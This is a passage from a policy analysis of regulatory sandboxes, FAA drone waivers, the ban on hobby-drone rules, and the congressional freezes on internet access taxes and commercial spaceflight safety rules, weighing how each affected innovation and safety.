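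CGAP reviewed public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes for *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* and reported little evidence that the sandboxes had produced formal rule changes. It added that the effects might be informal, as when a regulator rethinks its interpretation of an existing rule, or might take longer to appear.

A few sandbox tests can be linked to specific rules. In Malaysia, the currency exchange company MoneyMatch tested facial recognition as a way to verify customers remotely. It completed the test in June 2019, and in December the central bank published draft requirements for remote identity checks. Kenya's securities regulator used a test by Pezesha, an online platform for lending to small businesses, to develop guidelines on crowdfunding. Dubai's financial regulator studied the online investment adviser Sarwa during its test and then developed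 rules for that kind of service. In each case, the regulator needed rules for a new kind of service, and the test gave it a working example.

Even in these cases, the regulator might have changed the rules without a sandbox. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* concludes from the Malaysian case that tests may inform a rule change without necessarily prompting it. Some policymakers told the World Bank that the useful part was the open conversation with companies, which a regulator can have without running a test. Singapore's regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and three-quarters of the applications ended with the firm withdrawing or going ahead without a test. Advice is also cheaper. Regulators in the survey reported spending between $25,000 and more than $1 million on their sandboxes and employing up to 25 full-time staff.

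South Korea has published the clearest count of regulations changed through a sandbox. Its Financial Services Commission (FSC) has run one since April 2019 that exempts firms from particular regulations for up to four years. Participants can ask the government to revise regulations that obstruct them, and the government may extend their exemptions by 18 months. When the programme had 110 services, an FSC count listed exemptions from 62 regulations and completed improvements in eight areas. The FSC's *Meaningful Improvements in Financial Services Made Possible by Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2021) reports that by April 2021 the programme had 139 services, and the government had improved 14 of 68 regulations, about a fifth, and was preparing changes to 22 more.

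In South Korea, a sandbox exemption became a general rule. Financial companies had to keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, so they needed sandbox approval to use cloud software on their internal networks. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) announced that from April 20, 2026, any financial company that met certain security requirements could use such software without case-by-case approval.

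The Korean figures are much stronger evidence of rule changes than a survey, but the FSC decides what counts as an improvement. A sandbox built around exemptions is also better at revealing rules that are too strict than rules that are missing, because companies apply when an existing rule blocks them.

### Investment and consumer safety

Regulators and researchers have measured the success of sandboxes mostly by funding and business growth, and much less by consumer safety. The FCA's main indicators were completed tests, new investment and product launches. It also reported that every test had followed its standard consumer protection safeguards, but that is little evidence of how customers fared afterwards. Kim (2026) reports in *Lee Eog-weon* that South Korean officials credit their sandbox with 6.23 trillion won of investment and 4,794 jobs by the end of March 2026.

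The academic work has the same gap. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. The later version of their study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that participants were more likely to survive and filed more patents, but these are still benefits to firms.

Some tests did measure benefits to customers. One British participant sent money to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5 to 50 percent cheaper than the best alternative. In another test, customers who used a savings tool saved significantly more than a comparable group without it. These results are useful, but they come from small, closely supervised tests, so a regulator cannot use them to predict what will happen when millions of people use a product and nobody checks each transaction.

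As of 2020, the World Bank had found no recorded consumer complaints against a sandbox firm in any country. This is mildly reassuring, but most sandboxes were only a few years old, and a bad loan or pension may take much longer to hurt someone. The World Bank suggested surveying customers after tests because regulators might otherwise miss problems.

### No-action letters and state sandboxes in the United States

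The United States divides financial regulation among many federal and state bodies, so no single agency could copy the British model in full. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offered no-action letters and later added a sandbox.

The CFPB's best-known case was Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning to judge borrowers. Upstart considers education and employment history alongside conventional credit data, which raised the concern that its model might discriminate unlawfully. The CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter covering the main federal law against discrimination in lending, and Upstart kept supplying it with test results. The CFPB therefore had figures on what customers gained, which is unusual for a regulator. According to the World Bank, it reported in 2019 that the model approved 27 percent more borrowers than a traditional one, at interest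 rates 16 percent lower.

In June 2022 the CFPB ended Upstart's no-action letter at the company's request, because Upstart wanted to change its model without waiting for the agency to review the changes. A no-action letter covers a product as the regulator examined it, so it is a poor fit for a company that keeps improving its software. In September 2022 the CFPB withdrew both its no-action letter policy and its sandbox, after concluding that they had failed to encourage innovation that benefits consumers. It issued new policies for both in January 2025.

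Individual states also opened sandboxes. Arizona launched the first in 2018, but few companies joined. A state can relax only its own rules, so participants still had to obey federal law. Permission to operate in Arizona also does little for an online lender that wants customers nationwide. The World Bank warns that in a market with few fintech firms, the benefits of a sandbox may not justify the resources a regulator puts into it, and a single state can easily be such a market.

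### Criticisms and replies

Hilary Allen, an American law professor, argues that sandboxes weaken consumer protection, because the rules that a sandbox relaxes often exist to protect the people on whom the company tests its product. Defenders reply that a good sandbox replaces these rules with closer supervision, limits on the number of customers and a requirement to compensate anyone who loses money.

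The reply is convincing for the British sandbox, where firms still need a licence and customers keep their legal claims. It is weaker elsewhere. In the CGAP and World Bank survey, only about 70 percent of the regulators with sandboxes had consumer safeguards. The Korean services had 3.58 million users by the end of 2020, far more than a regulator needs for a test.

Allen also warns that regulators may compete for companies by offering them easier terms. In the survey, regulators commonly said they started innovation programmes to attract business and to understand new technology. But they can attract companies with quick answers and good advice, without lowering their standards. Some regulators have declined to compete. Germany's financial supervisors chose not to open a sandbox, partly because promoting competition was not a main part of their legal mandate and partly because they feared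 conflicts of interest. More than 50 authorities and international bodies cooperate through the Global Financial Innovation Network, although this does not remove the incentive to compete.

Admitting a company to a sandbox can also make its product look safer than anyone has shown it to be, a danger that Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska, who study the politics of finance, call "riskwashing". Investors or customers may take admission as a sign that the product is safe, even though the FCA selects firms partly for novelty and readiness to test.

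The funding research gives this criticism some support. Cornelli and colleagues found that the sandbox helped small and young firms most and brought in more foreign and first-time investors. These investors know relatively little about a firm, so they have the most reason to rely on the regulator's judgement. Cornelli and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because good firms often struggle to prove their quality. Hellmann and colleagues quote interviews by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that acceptance into the sandbox made firms more credible to customers as well as investors.

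Whether this amounts to riskwashing depends on how accurately the regulator judges risk. FCA officials review a firm's technology and security and may demand extra capital, so acceptance carries some information about risk. Participants' higher survival rate also suggests that investors were not simply fooled, although the extra money may have kept some firms alive. Professional investors can also make their own inquiries, which ordinary customers usually can't do. Nobody has measured how many of those customers mistake a sandbox test for an endorsement.

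Other critics object that a sandbox gives its participants an unfair advantage over companies outside it. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has worried that a regulator running a sandbox could become a gatekeeper and slow innovation. The growth Hellmann and colleagues found among non-participants partly answers both concerns, since it suggests that one firm's test can help others enter the market.

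South Korea is making the advantage larger. In June 2026 the FSC announced that firms would receive exclusive operating rights when they entered the sandbox, instead of when they obtained a formal licence. The Asia Business Daily's *FSC to Grant Exclusive Operation Rights Immediately Upon Fintech Sandbox Designation* reports that successful participants will also get extra points when they apply for the licence. These measures protect small companies from larger ones that might copy their ideas, but they also limit the regulator's freedom to refuse a licence later. If a small British test goes badly, the FCA can refuse a full licence and few people will notice, but the FSC would find it much harder to refuse one to a company that has operated for four years with exclusive rights and perhaps hundreds of thousands of customers.

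So far the FSC has complained of the opposite problem, that too few innovative companies move stably from the sandbox into the regular financial system. It plans to review each service every year and quickly revise regulations for services that perform well. The FSC could also use these reviews to catch harmful services before they become too popular to stop, if it examines what happens to customers as closely as it counts investment and jobs.

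## Did waivers or a ban on rules serve drone safety better?

Financial sandboxes in different countries are hard to compare because laws and markets differ so much. American drones allow a closer comparison because Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the air safety regulator, opposite instructions about the same technology in a single statute in February 2012. Section 333 allowed commercial drones to fly by special permission before general rules existed. Section 336 forbade the FAA from making rules for model aircraft, including hobby drones.

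A photographer who sold drone pictures of a roof needed federal permission to fly, but a neighbour could fly an identical drone over the same roof for fun without it. Companies had to keep their drones on the ground until the FAA acted.

### Exemptions and waivers for commercial drones

The FAA was supposed to finish a general rule for small drones by August 2014. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, warned that the agency would miss the deadline because of unresolved technological, regulatory and privacy issues (DOT OIG, 2014). In September 2014, the FAA began to let individual companies fly drones before the rule was finished, starting with six film and television producers. It called these permissions "exemptions", and it calls similar permissions under its later small-drone rule "waivers".

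The FAA published its draft of the general rule in February 2015, only five months after the first exemptions, so those early flights could have had little influence on its design. The exemptions did let businesses start work, and the FAA granted thousands of them before it issued the final rule in June 2016. But DOT OIG (2016) found that the FAA's field offices received too little information about where and when most drones would fly, which made it hard to check on operators.

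The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, covers drones under 55 pounds. A commercial pilot who passed a knowledge test could now fly without individual permission, but only by day, within sight of the drone and away from people and moving vehicles. Anyone who wanted to fly outside these limits could apply for a waiver. The application had to describe the flight, its hazards and how the operator would reduce them.

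Waivers for flight beyond the operator's sight became the most important commercially, because a pipeline inspection or delivery round may cover many miles. The danger on such flights is that the operator cannot see a helicopter or crop duster approaching the drone.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 17,098 applications to the FAA for drone waivers of all kinds from fiscal years 2019 to 2021 (*Drones*, 2023). The FAA approved about 20 percent and denied about 63 percent, and applicants withdrew most of the rest. FAA officials attributed most of the denials to incomplete applications, but more than half of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said that the FAA had not made clear what would satisfy it. One FAA office told a company that it would get its waiver, and another office later told the company that it would not.

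The FAA replied that it was still working out how to judge new equipment and that applicants had to prove their flights were safe. This frustrated companies, but it was a cautious way to handle an unfamiliar risk because flights the FAA did not understand stayed illegal.

### What the pilot programmes taught the FAA

In October 2017, a presidential memorandum created the Integration Pilot Program to introduce more complex drone flights sooner. State, local and tribal governments led the projects and worked with drone companies. Nine of these lead participants stayed in the programme, which ran until October 2020 and included more than 21,000 flights. For example, a team in North Carolina delivered medical specimens, and the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma used drones to put fresh bait in feral hog traps.

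In its final report on the programme, the FAA said the results had helped it develop a certification process for small drones, a procedure for assessing the risks of proposed flights, and tests of whether mobile phone networks could carry a drone's control signals. The FAA also concluded that it needed to move from waivers to permanent regulations, because case-by-case approval would not work for large numbers of flights.

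The inspector general's audit, DOT OIG (2022), was less favourable, finding that the programme had made progress but had not fully met participants' expectations. Problems with planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation had held the programme back. The FAA carried some lessons into the next programme, but the audit found that many of the difficulties remained and that it was unclear when economically viable flight beyond the operator's sight would be possible across the country.

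The pilot thus improved how the FAA judged individual proposals but did not produce a general rule for the flights companies most wanted. This may be partly because many of its flights were routine. In 2019, 62 percent took place under Part 107 without any waiver, and only 29 percent included advanced operations such as flight over people or beyond the operator's sight.

The successor programme, BEYOND, began in October 2020 with eight of the nine lead participants and concentrated on flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). According to *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025), which describes the inspector general's audit of this work, approvals for such flights rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The 2023 figure presumably counts individual operations, since the audit found only 190 BVLOS waivers by October 2024, held by 134 operators.

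BEYOND's participants flew drones beyond the operator's sight more than 44,000 times, but on about 98 percent of those flights a visual observer helped look out for other aircraft. In the FAA's other partnership programmes, every flight had an observer. Two participants made 95 percent of BEYOND's flights beyond the operator's sight, so those flights represented few kinds of operation.

The observers made the tests safer, but they also kept the tests from producing some of the evidence that a general rule would need. A delivery company cannot afford to post people along every route, so the FAA has to know whether a drone can avoid other aircraft without them. Thousands of uneventful flights with an observer provide little evidence of whether it can.

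Even the figure for observers may be wrong. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that FAA records showed one operator flying with observers when the operator said it had flown without them. The inspector general also found that the FAA had filed some operators under the wrong programme. The FAA had also stopped collecting data on economic and social benefits because the staff writing the new rule decided they did not need it.

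The inspector general recommended that the FAA put all its data on these flights into one searchable collection, and the FAA agreed. In March 2026, however, the inspector general's office told Congress that the FAA was "not using comprehensive data from across the Agency to inform rulemaking" (Behm, 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*).

### The slow arrival of Part 108

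A general rule for flight beyond the operator's sight has taken much longer than the small-drone rule. An advisory committee that the FAA set up in 2021 delivered its recommendations in March 2022. FAA officials then told GAO they expected to publish a proposal in early 2024.

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress required the proposal by September 16, 2024. Robbins (2025), testifying for the drone trade association AUVSI, said the FAA sent a draft to the Department of Transportation in late July 2024. The government published it on August 7, 2025, more than a year later. The proposed rule, Part 108, would replace most individual waivers with standard permits and certificates.

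An executive order had called for a final rule by February 1, 2026, but the FAA reopened public comments in January, and the rule did not reach the White House office that reviews regulations until July 10. The 2024 Act gave the FAA until December 7, 2026, to finish. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the rule was still under review.

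One remaining dispute concerns right of way. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a pilot whose aircraft does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone, with exceptions such as around airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA sought more comments on this part of the rule and on the equipment aircraft would use to broadcast their positions.

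Existing waivers give only limited guidance on this question. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flying drones beyond the operator's sight by December 2025, and that most relied on a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast. Many gliders, balloons and crop dusters aren't required to broadcast their position. Cameras, microphones and radar can detect them, but fewer waivers have tested these methods, so the FAA has the least experience with the aircraft that are hardest for drones to detect.

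### Did waivers help or delay the general rule?

Waivers helped the FAA relax at least one simple restriction. Before 2021, commercial drone pilots needed a waiver to fly at night, and night waivers were by far the most common kind. In January 2021, the FAA issued a rule letting any pilot with the right training and a drone with suitable lights fly at night. When it proposed the change in 2019, it cited its experience with the waivers. Thousands of operators had asked to do nearly the same thing, so their flights were a reasonable guide to what would happen under a general rule.

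Flight beyond the operator's line of sight is more complicated, and here the FAA made poor use of the information in waiver applications. Each application detailed the risks and how the operator would control them, but the FAA analysed the applications mainly to see how quickly it was processing them. Its database had no field that would let officials easily find the complex cases. The FAA adopted a formal procedure for learning lessons in April 2024, but in March 2026 GAO reported that it was still not analysing waiver data to identify lessons.

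Some knowledge probably reached the rule in other ways. The 2022 advisory committee included drone manufacturers and operators. FAA staff who had spent years reviewing waivers could also remember common problems without a database. But personal experience is easily lost when people leave, and all but one of BEYOND's lead participants had a change of FAA programme manager.

Waivers could also have delayed the rule by reducing the pressure for it. A company that already has permission to fly has less reason to lobby for general permission, and it may benefit if competitors have to wait. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports a concern that parts of the proposed rule would take away freedoms operators already have under their waivers. Operators who would lose those freedoms have a reason to oppose the rule.

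Waivers did not seem to satisfy the industry as a whole. Robbins told Congress that the proposal was 261 days late and that "every single day matters". His association celebrated a sharp rise in waivers in 2024 but argued that they were never a long-term solution, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. At an industry event covered in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the head of the delivery company Zipline said that investors needed to know what the rules would be. Waivers did not give investors that certainty, because nobody could predict whether the FAA would approve the next application.

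The later delays also had causes largely unrelated to waivers. The draft spent about a year at the Department of Transportation. A long government shutdown then interrupted work on the final rule, and the department reopened the comment period partly because it feared tying companies to technology that would soon be outdated. A department official said the department also wanted to avoid protecting established companies from new ones.

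The FAA deliberately took an "operations first" approach, allowing some flights so that it could learn from them before writing the rules. This may have made it easier to postpone the rule, because urgent or promising projects could go ahead under waivers. But there is no good evidence that the FAA would have written a sound rule sooner if it had refused all waivers, and it would have had even less experience to work from.

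The long wait mainly hurt companies and the people they might have served. A slow rule can lead to deaths as well as lost profits, because some drone services could make people safer. In Reno, for example, the Integration Pilot Program explored using drones to carry defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest.

### The ban on rules for hobby drones

Under section 336, which had no end date, the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The ban applied only if the owner flew for recreation and followed the safety guidelines of a national community organisation. The aircraft also had to stay within sight, give way to crewed aircraft and normally weigh no more than 55 pounds. Anyone flying within five miles of an airport had to notify it.

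These conditions made sense for traditional model aircraft clubs, whose members often built their own planes and learned from each other. But within about three years, shops were selling cheap camera drones to people who had never heard of the clubs. By late 2016, pilots and others were reporting more than 100 drone sightings a month to the FAA. The reports did not always identify the drone or its owner, so nobody knows how many of the drones belonged to hobbyists.

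The statute let the FAA take action against a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft, but the agency first had to find the operator, who might be a mile from the drone and gone before the police arrived. Registration and electronic identification would have helped, but both required new rules that Congress had blocked.

The FAA introduced compulsory registration anyway in December 2015, just before a holiday season in which it expected many people to receive drones. Owners of drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds had to pay $5 and mark a registration number on each aircraft.

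John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the rule. The FAA argued that an older statute already required every aircraft to have a registration and that it had merely chosen not to enforce that requirement against hobbyists. It also cited its general duty to improve safety. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, decided on May 19, 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the rule plainly concerned model aircraft and that section 336 plainly forbade it. He added that Congress could change the law if it thought registration was a good idea.

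Congress restored the registration rule in a defence spending law on December 12, 2017. On October 5, 2018, it repealed section 336. Recreational pilots could still fly without a commercial pilot's certificate, but they now had to pass a safety test and get permission to fly in controlled airspace, which surrounds busy airports. The new law also expressly allowed the FAA to require hobbyists to use remote identification.

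Under remote identification, a drone broadcasts by radio its identity, its location and the position of its control station or take-off point, so the authorities can trace a dangerous flight to its pilot. The FAA published the rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had to comply from September 2022 and pilots from September 2023, although the FAA delayed enforcement against pilots until March 2024. The court that had struck down registration upheld the new rule in July 2022.

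### How long did the ban delay each measure?

The court's decision in *Taylor* left hobbyists without a valid registration rule for 207 days, the only delay that the ban certainly caused. For the other measures, the time that passed is only an upper limit on the delay the ban caused, because the FAA might not have acted sooner without it. The table counts from August 29, 2016, when Part 107 took effect and the FAA could have given hobbyists the same test and airspace requirements as commercial pilots.

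| Measure | When it applied | Delay that the ban could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Hobbyists from December 21, 2015, with a gap from May 19 to December 12, 2017 | Almost 7 months, plus any delay before the 2015 rule |
| Permission to fly in controlled airspace | Commercial pilots from August 29, 2016; hobbyists from May 17, 2019 | At most 25 months of a 33-month gap |
| Knowledge test | Commercial pilots from August 29, 2016; hobbyists from June 22, 2021 | At most 25 months of a 58-month gap |
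| Remote identification | Both groups from September 16, 2023 | At most 27 months, and possibly none |

The FAA did not launch its online knowledge test for hobbyists until almost 33 months after Congress required it. This delay after the repeal was longer than any the ban could have caused. Once a freeze ends, an agency still has to design and implement the measure.

Remote identification is harder to judge. Congress asked for standards in July 2016, about 27 months before it repealed the ban. The FAA could have imposed them on commercial drones during that time, but commercial pilots got the requirement on the same day as hobbyists. This suggests that technical and administrative problems caused much of the delay. The ban may still have contributed, because a system that left out most hobby drones would have been of limited use to police. Members of an FAA advisory committee disagreed in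 2017 about whether to include hobbyists.

### Which approach was safer?

Waivers protected safety better than the ban on rules, judged by what the FAA could do when it saw a problem. It could reject a risky commercial flight or require an observer, and change its conditions as it learned more. For hobby drones, which the ban covered, it could usually act only after someone had flown dangerously, and a court struck down its registration system for them.

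There is no comparable evidence on accidents. Behm reports about 93 notifications of drone incidents in January 2026, close to the monthly figure from 2016 even though drones have become much more common. But the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, and neither separates commercial from hobby flights.

The groups also posed different risks. A hobbyist flying a light drone within sight generally needs less supervision than a company sending heavier aircraft across a city, so lighter rules for hobbyists were reasonable. But the FAA expected about 1.87 million recreational drones in 2025, compared with about a million commercial ones, so the total risk from hobby flights could be large even if the risk per flight was small.

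The ban would also have done more damage if the FAA had obeyed it from the start. The registration rule was in force for 17 months before the court struck it down, and hundreds of thousands of owners signed up in that time. A more cautious agency might never have required registration, and Congress would then have had no working system to restore.

Congress repealed Section 336 within seven years, which limited how much harm the ban could do. But Congress has repeatedly extended a similar ban on safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. Section 336 was unusually vulnerable because it protected hobbyists, whom commercial drone companies wanted regulated. The companies needed to share the same airspace and campaigned for repeal.

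## Did temporary freezes on internet taxes and spaceflight rules end on time?

Congress set end dates for its freezes on internet access taxes and spaceflight safety rules, unlike its ban on rules for hobby drones, but it extended both. In 1998 it barred states for three years from introducing taxes on internet access, and that ban is now permanent. In 2004 it barred the FAA for eight years from making most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. That ban is still in force and will have lasted 23 years if it ends as scheduled on January 1, 2028. Supporters of a freeze on AI rules cite both as models.

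### The ban on internet access taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments from introducing taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a household's monthly bill. It also barred them from taxing an online purchase more heavily than the same purchase in a shop. An exception let the thirteen states that already taxed internet access continue to do so.

Congress extended the temporary ban on internet taxes eight times before making it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service brief *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

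| Year of law | New end date of the ban | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 1, 2001 | Original ban, with an exception for existing taxes |
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Adds DSL connections and leaves out internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Ends the exception for states that had repealed their taxes |
| 2014 | December 11, 2014 | None |
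| 2014 | October 1, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | December 11, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | December 22, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | October 1, 2016 | None |
| 2016 | No end date | Ends the exception for older taxes on June 30, 2020 |

The internet tax ban lapsed in November 2003 and Congress did not renew it until the following year, but no lapse was permanent. Congress put most of the short extensions of 2014 and 2015 into spending laws, which it had to pass anyway to keep the government open.

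Congress also had to keep deciding what the ban covered. Before the 2004 extension, some states taxed DSL, which carries broadband over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service rather than internet access. Congress rewrote the definition to include DSL and gave those states until November 2005 to stop. The same law let states tax phone calls made over the internet. Some retailers also tested the limits by setting up separate "dot-com" subsidiaries that they said did not have to collect sales tax.

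The exception for older taxes steadily narrowed. Several of the 13 states dropped their taxes voluntarily, and the 2007 law barred those states from reinstating them. By 2016 only seven states still collected the tax. Congress let their exception expire in 2020 but kept the ban, which ended their power to collect it.

### What the tax ban cost and achieved

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimated in 2014 that the ban could cost state and local governments up to $6.5 billion a year. The estimate assumes that all of them would otherwise have applied their sales taxes to internet access, which is unlikely. California passed its own ban in 1999, and other states gave up taxes that federal law allowed them to keep. The seven states that still taxed internet access collected about $563 million a year, so they stood to lose roughly that much in 2020.

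The main argument for the ban was that cheaper access would bring more people online. Each new user also benefits existing users, who gain another person to write to or trade with. But a tax exemption for everyone mostly benefits households that would have bought internet access anyway. Only about 6 percent of American adults who stayed offline in 2013 gave the cost of access as their reason, so the ban's effect on internet use was probably small by then. It may have been larger in 1998, when fewer people had tried the internet. The Congressional Research Service expects, on economic grounds, that the ban increased use somewhat, but doesn't estimate by how much.

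In 2004 Congress ordered the GAO to study how the internet tax ban affected state revenue and the spread of broadband. The GAO published two reports in 2006, and a year later Congress extended the ban by seven years, its longest extension.

The ban appealed to the public because it kept a new tax off their monthly bills. It also spared internet providers from dealing with thousands of separate tax jurisdictions. The National Governors Association objected to the loss of state autonomy and wanted a narrower definition of internet access, but it was asking Congress to allow a tax that voters would notice.

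The tax ban is good evidence that a temporary freeze can become permanent, but poor evidence that freezing safety rules is harmless. If Congress lifted the ban, a state could start collecting the tax within months. The delay would have lost the state some revenue, which it could partly replace with other taxes, but would have hurt nobody. A safety rule adopted ten years late can't help the people injured in the meantime.

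### What the FAA may regulate aboard a spacecraft

The spaceflight freeze is a closer precedent because it concerns safety. In 2004 SpaceShipOne made the first privately run crewed spaceflight, and companies hoped to sell tickets to tourists. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of that year gave the government authority over the safety of people on board but delayed most uses of that authority. Until the freeze ends, the FAA may not propose spacecraft design or operating rules meant to protect crew and passengers.

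The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) describes what the FAA can still do:

- **Protect the public on the ground.** Companies need a licence or permit to launch, and the FAA can set requirements for the crew because a crew that cannot control the spacecraft endangers people below. These requirements cover training, medical checks and life support. New Space Economy (2024) adds the ability to put out a cabin fire.
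- **Require informed consent.** A company must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record. It must also tell them that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe.
- **Respond to harm.** The FAA can restrict or ban a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board. It can also do so after an unplanned event that created a high risk of death or serious injury, even if everyone survived.

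The third power makes this freeze less severe than the ban on rules for hobby drones, which had no such exception. The FAA can use it after a near miss and does not have to wait for a death. But the rule must address a feature or practice that contributed to the event, so the FAA cannot use one company's faulty hatch to justify general standards for cabins, seats and escape systems.

Passengers also have limited recourse in court. The FAA must require companies and their passengers to sign waivers giving up claims against each other. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful even when a regulator cannot act, but these waivers weaken that threat.

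### The extensions

The freeze on spaceflight rules was due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to October 2015 and then to October 2023. Several short extensions followed, including ones to March 8 and May 11, 2024. The May date was then moved to January 1, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

The first extension was easy to defend because the eight-year period rested on a guess about the industry's growth that proved too optimistic. Seven private citizens flew to the International Space Station between 2001 and 2009, but on Russian government spacecraft. American companies did not begin carrying people regularly until after 2018, so by 2012 the FAA had had little chance to learn from their flights.

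By 2015 Congress seems to have recognised that a date alone was a poor guide to when rules would make sense. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act extended the freeze by eight years and required the FAA to propose measures of whether the industry and the government were ready for a new safety system. The FAA also had to report on the industry's voluntary standards, plan the transition and pay for an independent assessment.

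### A readiness test with no pass mark

The FAA published its indicators in October 2017. A later FAA document for lawmakers, *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities* (2023), lists them in three groups:

| Group | What the FAA would look at | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Industry readiness | Why people fly, the size of the industry and its safety | How willing insurers are to cover the flights |
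| Progress on a safety system | Voluntary reporting, shared standards and compliance | Whether companies share safety data with each other |
| Government readiness | Legal authority and expertise | The status of the learning period |

None of the indicators had a target. The FAA described them as guides meant to give Congress "maximum flexibility". One was circular because it treated the freeze itself as a sign that the government was not ready to regulate, so the government could not be fully ready by that measure until Congress let the freeze end.

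The FAA reported in 2019 that neither it nor the industry was ready, but by 2023 it had concluded that both were. Since early 2019, three companies had carried people on 18 licensed flights without a death or serious injury, and the passengers included tourists, celebrities and NASA astronauts. The second group of indicators was much worse. Companies had shown no interest in a voluntary reporting system, and their shared standards were "not as advanced as expected".

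The FAA gave several reasons for the slow progress on standards. Engineers who could write them were busy building spacecraft. Companies feared that reporting a safety problem would put off investors or help competitors, and space companies lacked the legal protection that airlines have for safety data they share with the government. The FAA also thought that the lack of regulation was part of the cause, since nobody had set performance requirements for the standards to meet.

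The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the independent assessment under a contract with the FAA. For *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) reviewed public documents and interviewed people in government, industry and the bodies that write technical standards. RAND could not directly assess individual companies' safety practices because the companies treated that information as proprietary. It also found that many of the FAA's indicators were too vague to measure. The people interviewed struggled to name a clear threshold for ending the freeze.

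Ligor and colleagues nevertheless recommended that Congress let the freeze expire. They wanted the industry to keep developing voluntary standards, the FAA to set up an advisory committee on rules, and Congress to give the FAA more resources. They did not recommend any particular safety rule or say when the first one should arrive. Ending the freeze would only have allowed the FAA to start proposing rules.

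Most of the interviewees thought that some parts of the industry's operations might be ready for regulation while others were not. This is a strong objection to a freeze that covers every occupant safety rule until a single date, because it delays the easy rules along with the hard ones. Rules on sharing accident data, for example, need much less agreement about engineering than rules on cabin design, and they would help a regulator learn.

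Ligor and colleagues did not find that the freeze, known as the "learning period", had supported the development of standards, measures of readiness or preparation for regulation. Nearly 20 years after the freeze began, the FAA still had no agreed way to tell whether the industry was ready.

### The industry's objections and the extension of 2024

The companies disagreed with the FAA and RAND. Every company flying people commercially from the United States belonged to the FAA's industry advisory group, the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC), and all of them called the learning period crucial. COMSTAC asked how the FAA had used its own indicators to reach its conclusion, which was a fair question because the indicators were so vague. It also did not expect the industry to be ready until flights were "routine and the flight rates substantial, which could take decades".

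A senior SpaceX executive argued that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow the development of safer technology. Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo is a rocket plane, while Blue Origin and SpaceX carry people in capsules, so a detailed rule written for one design could be useless or harmful for another. The FAA responded by planning performance-based rules, which set a safety result and let each company decide how to achieve it.

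The companies also doubted that the FAA had enough staff. SpaceX complained that ordinary launch licensing already overwhelmed the agency, and the GAO found in 2024 that the FAA's space office regularly had fewer employees than it was authorised to hire. But a freeze does not add staff. RAND had also seen the need for resources, but concluded that Congress should end the freeze and fund the office properly.

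Congress sided with the companies. In December 2024, less than a month before the freeze was due to end, negotiators released the final text of the annual defence bill. SpaceNews reported that one section of the 1,813-page bill extended the freeze. The section moved the end date from January 1, 2025, to January 1, 2028, and did not require new reports or updates to the old ones. The test of readiness therefore had no effect on the date. The 2015 law required Congress to receive the FAA's and RAND's findings but did not make the freeze depend on them.

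### The committee's report

The FAA had meanwhile set up the advisory committee that RAND recommended. It had 25 members from government and industry (Messier, 2023, *FAA Launches Human Spaceflight Rulemaking Committee*). An FAA (2023) membership list includes a government relations official from Blue Origin, the regulatory affairs director of a trade association and a representative of the National Safety Council.

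The FAA asked the committee how safe flights should be and how the government should oversee them. It suggested a middle way between informed consent and airliner regulation, which covers individual parts and materials. It also asked for consensus advice, which probably gave the companies on the committee considerable power over the result.

The committee reported in April 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) quotes its finding of no "urgent need for a new safety framework", because the industry "remains in an early development phase". The committee thought standards were developing about as fast as could be expected from an industry that had grown so little. It recommended a new list of readiness indicators and a permanent advisory body.

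The finding is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because the industry is small, with three companies making a handful of flights a year, and their engineers know the vehicles best. But Congress also gave "early development" as its reason for the freeze in 2004. Without a definition of when that phase ends, the companies can give the same reason in 2027 and 2030.

### Two readings of the safety record

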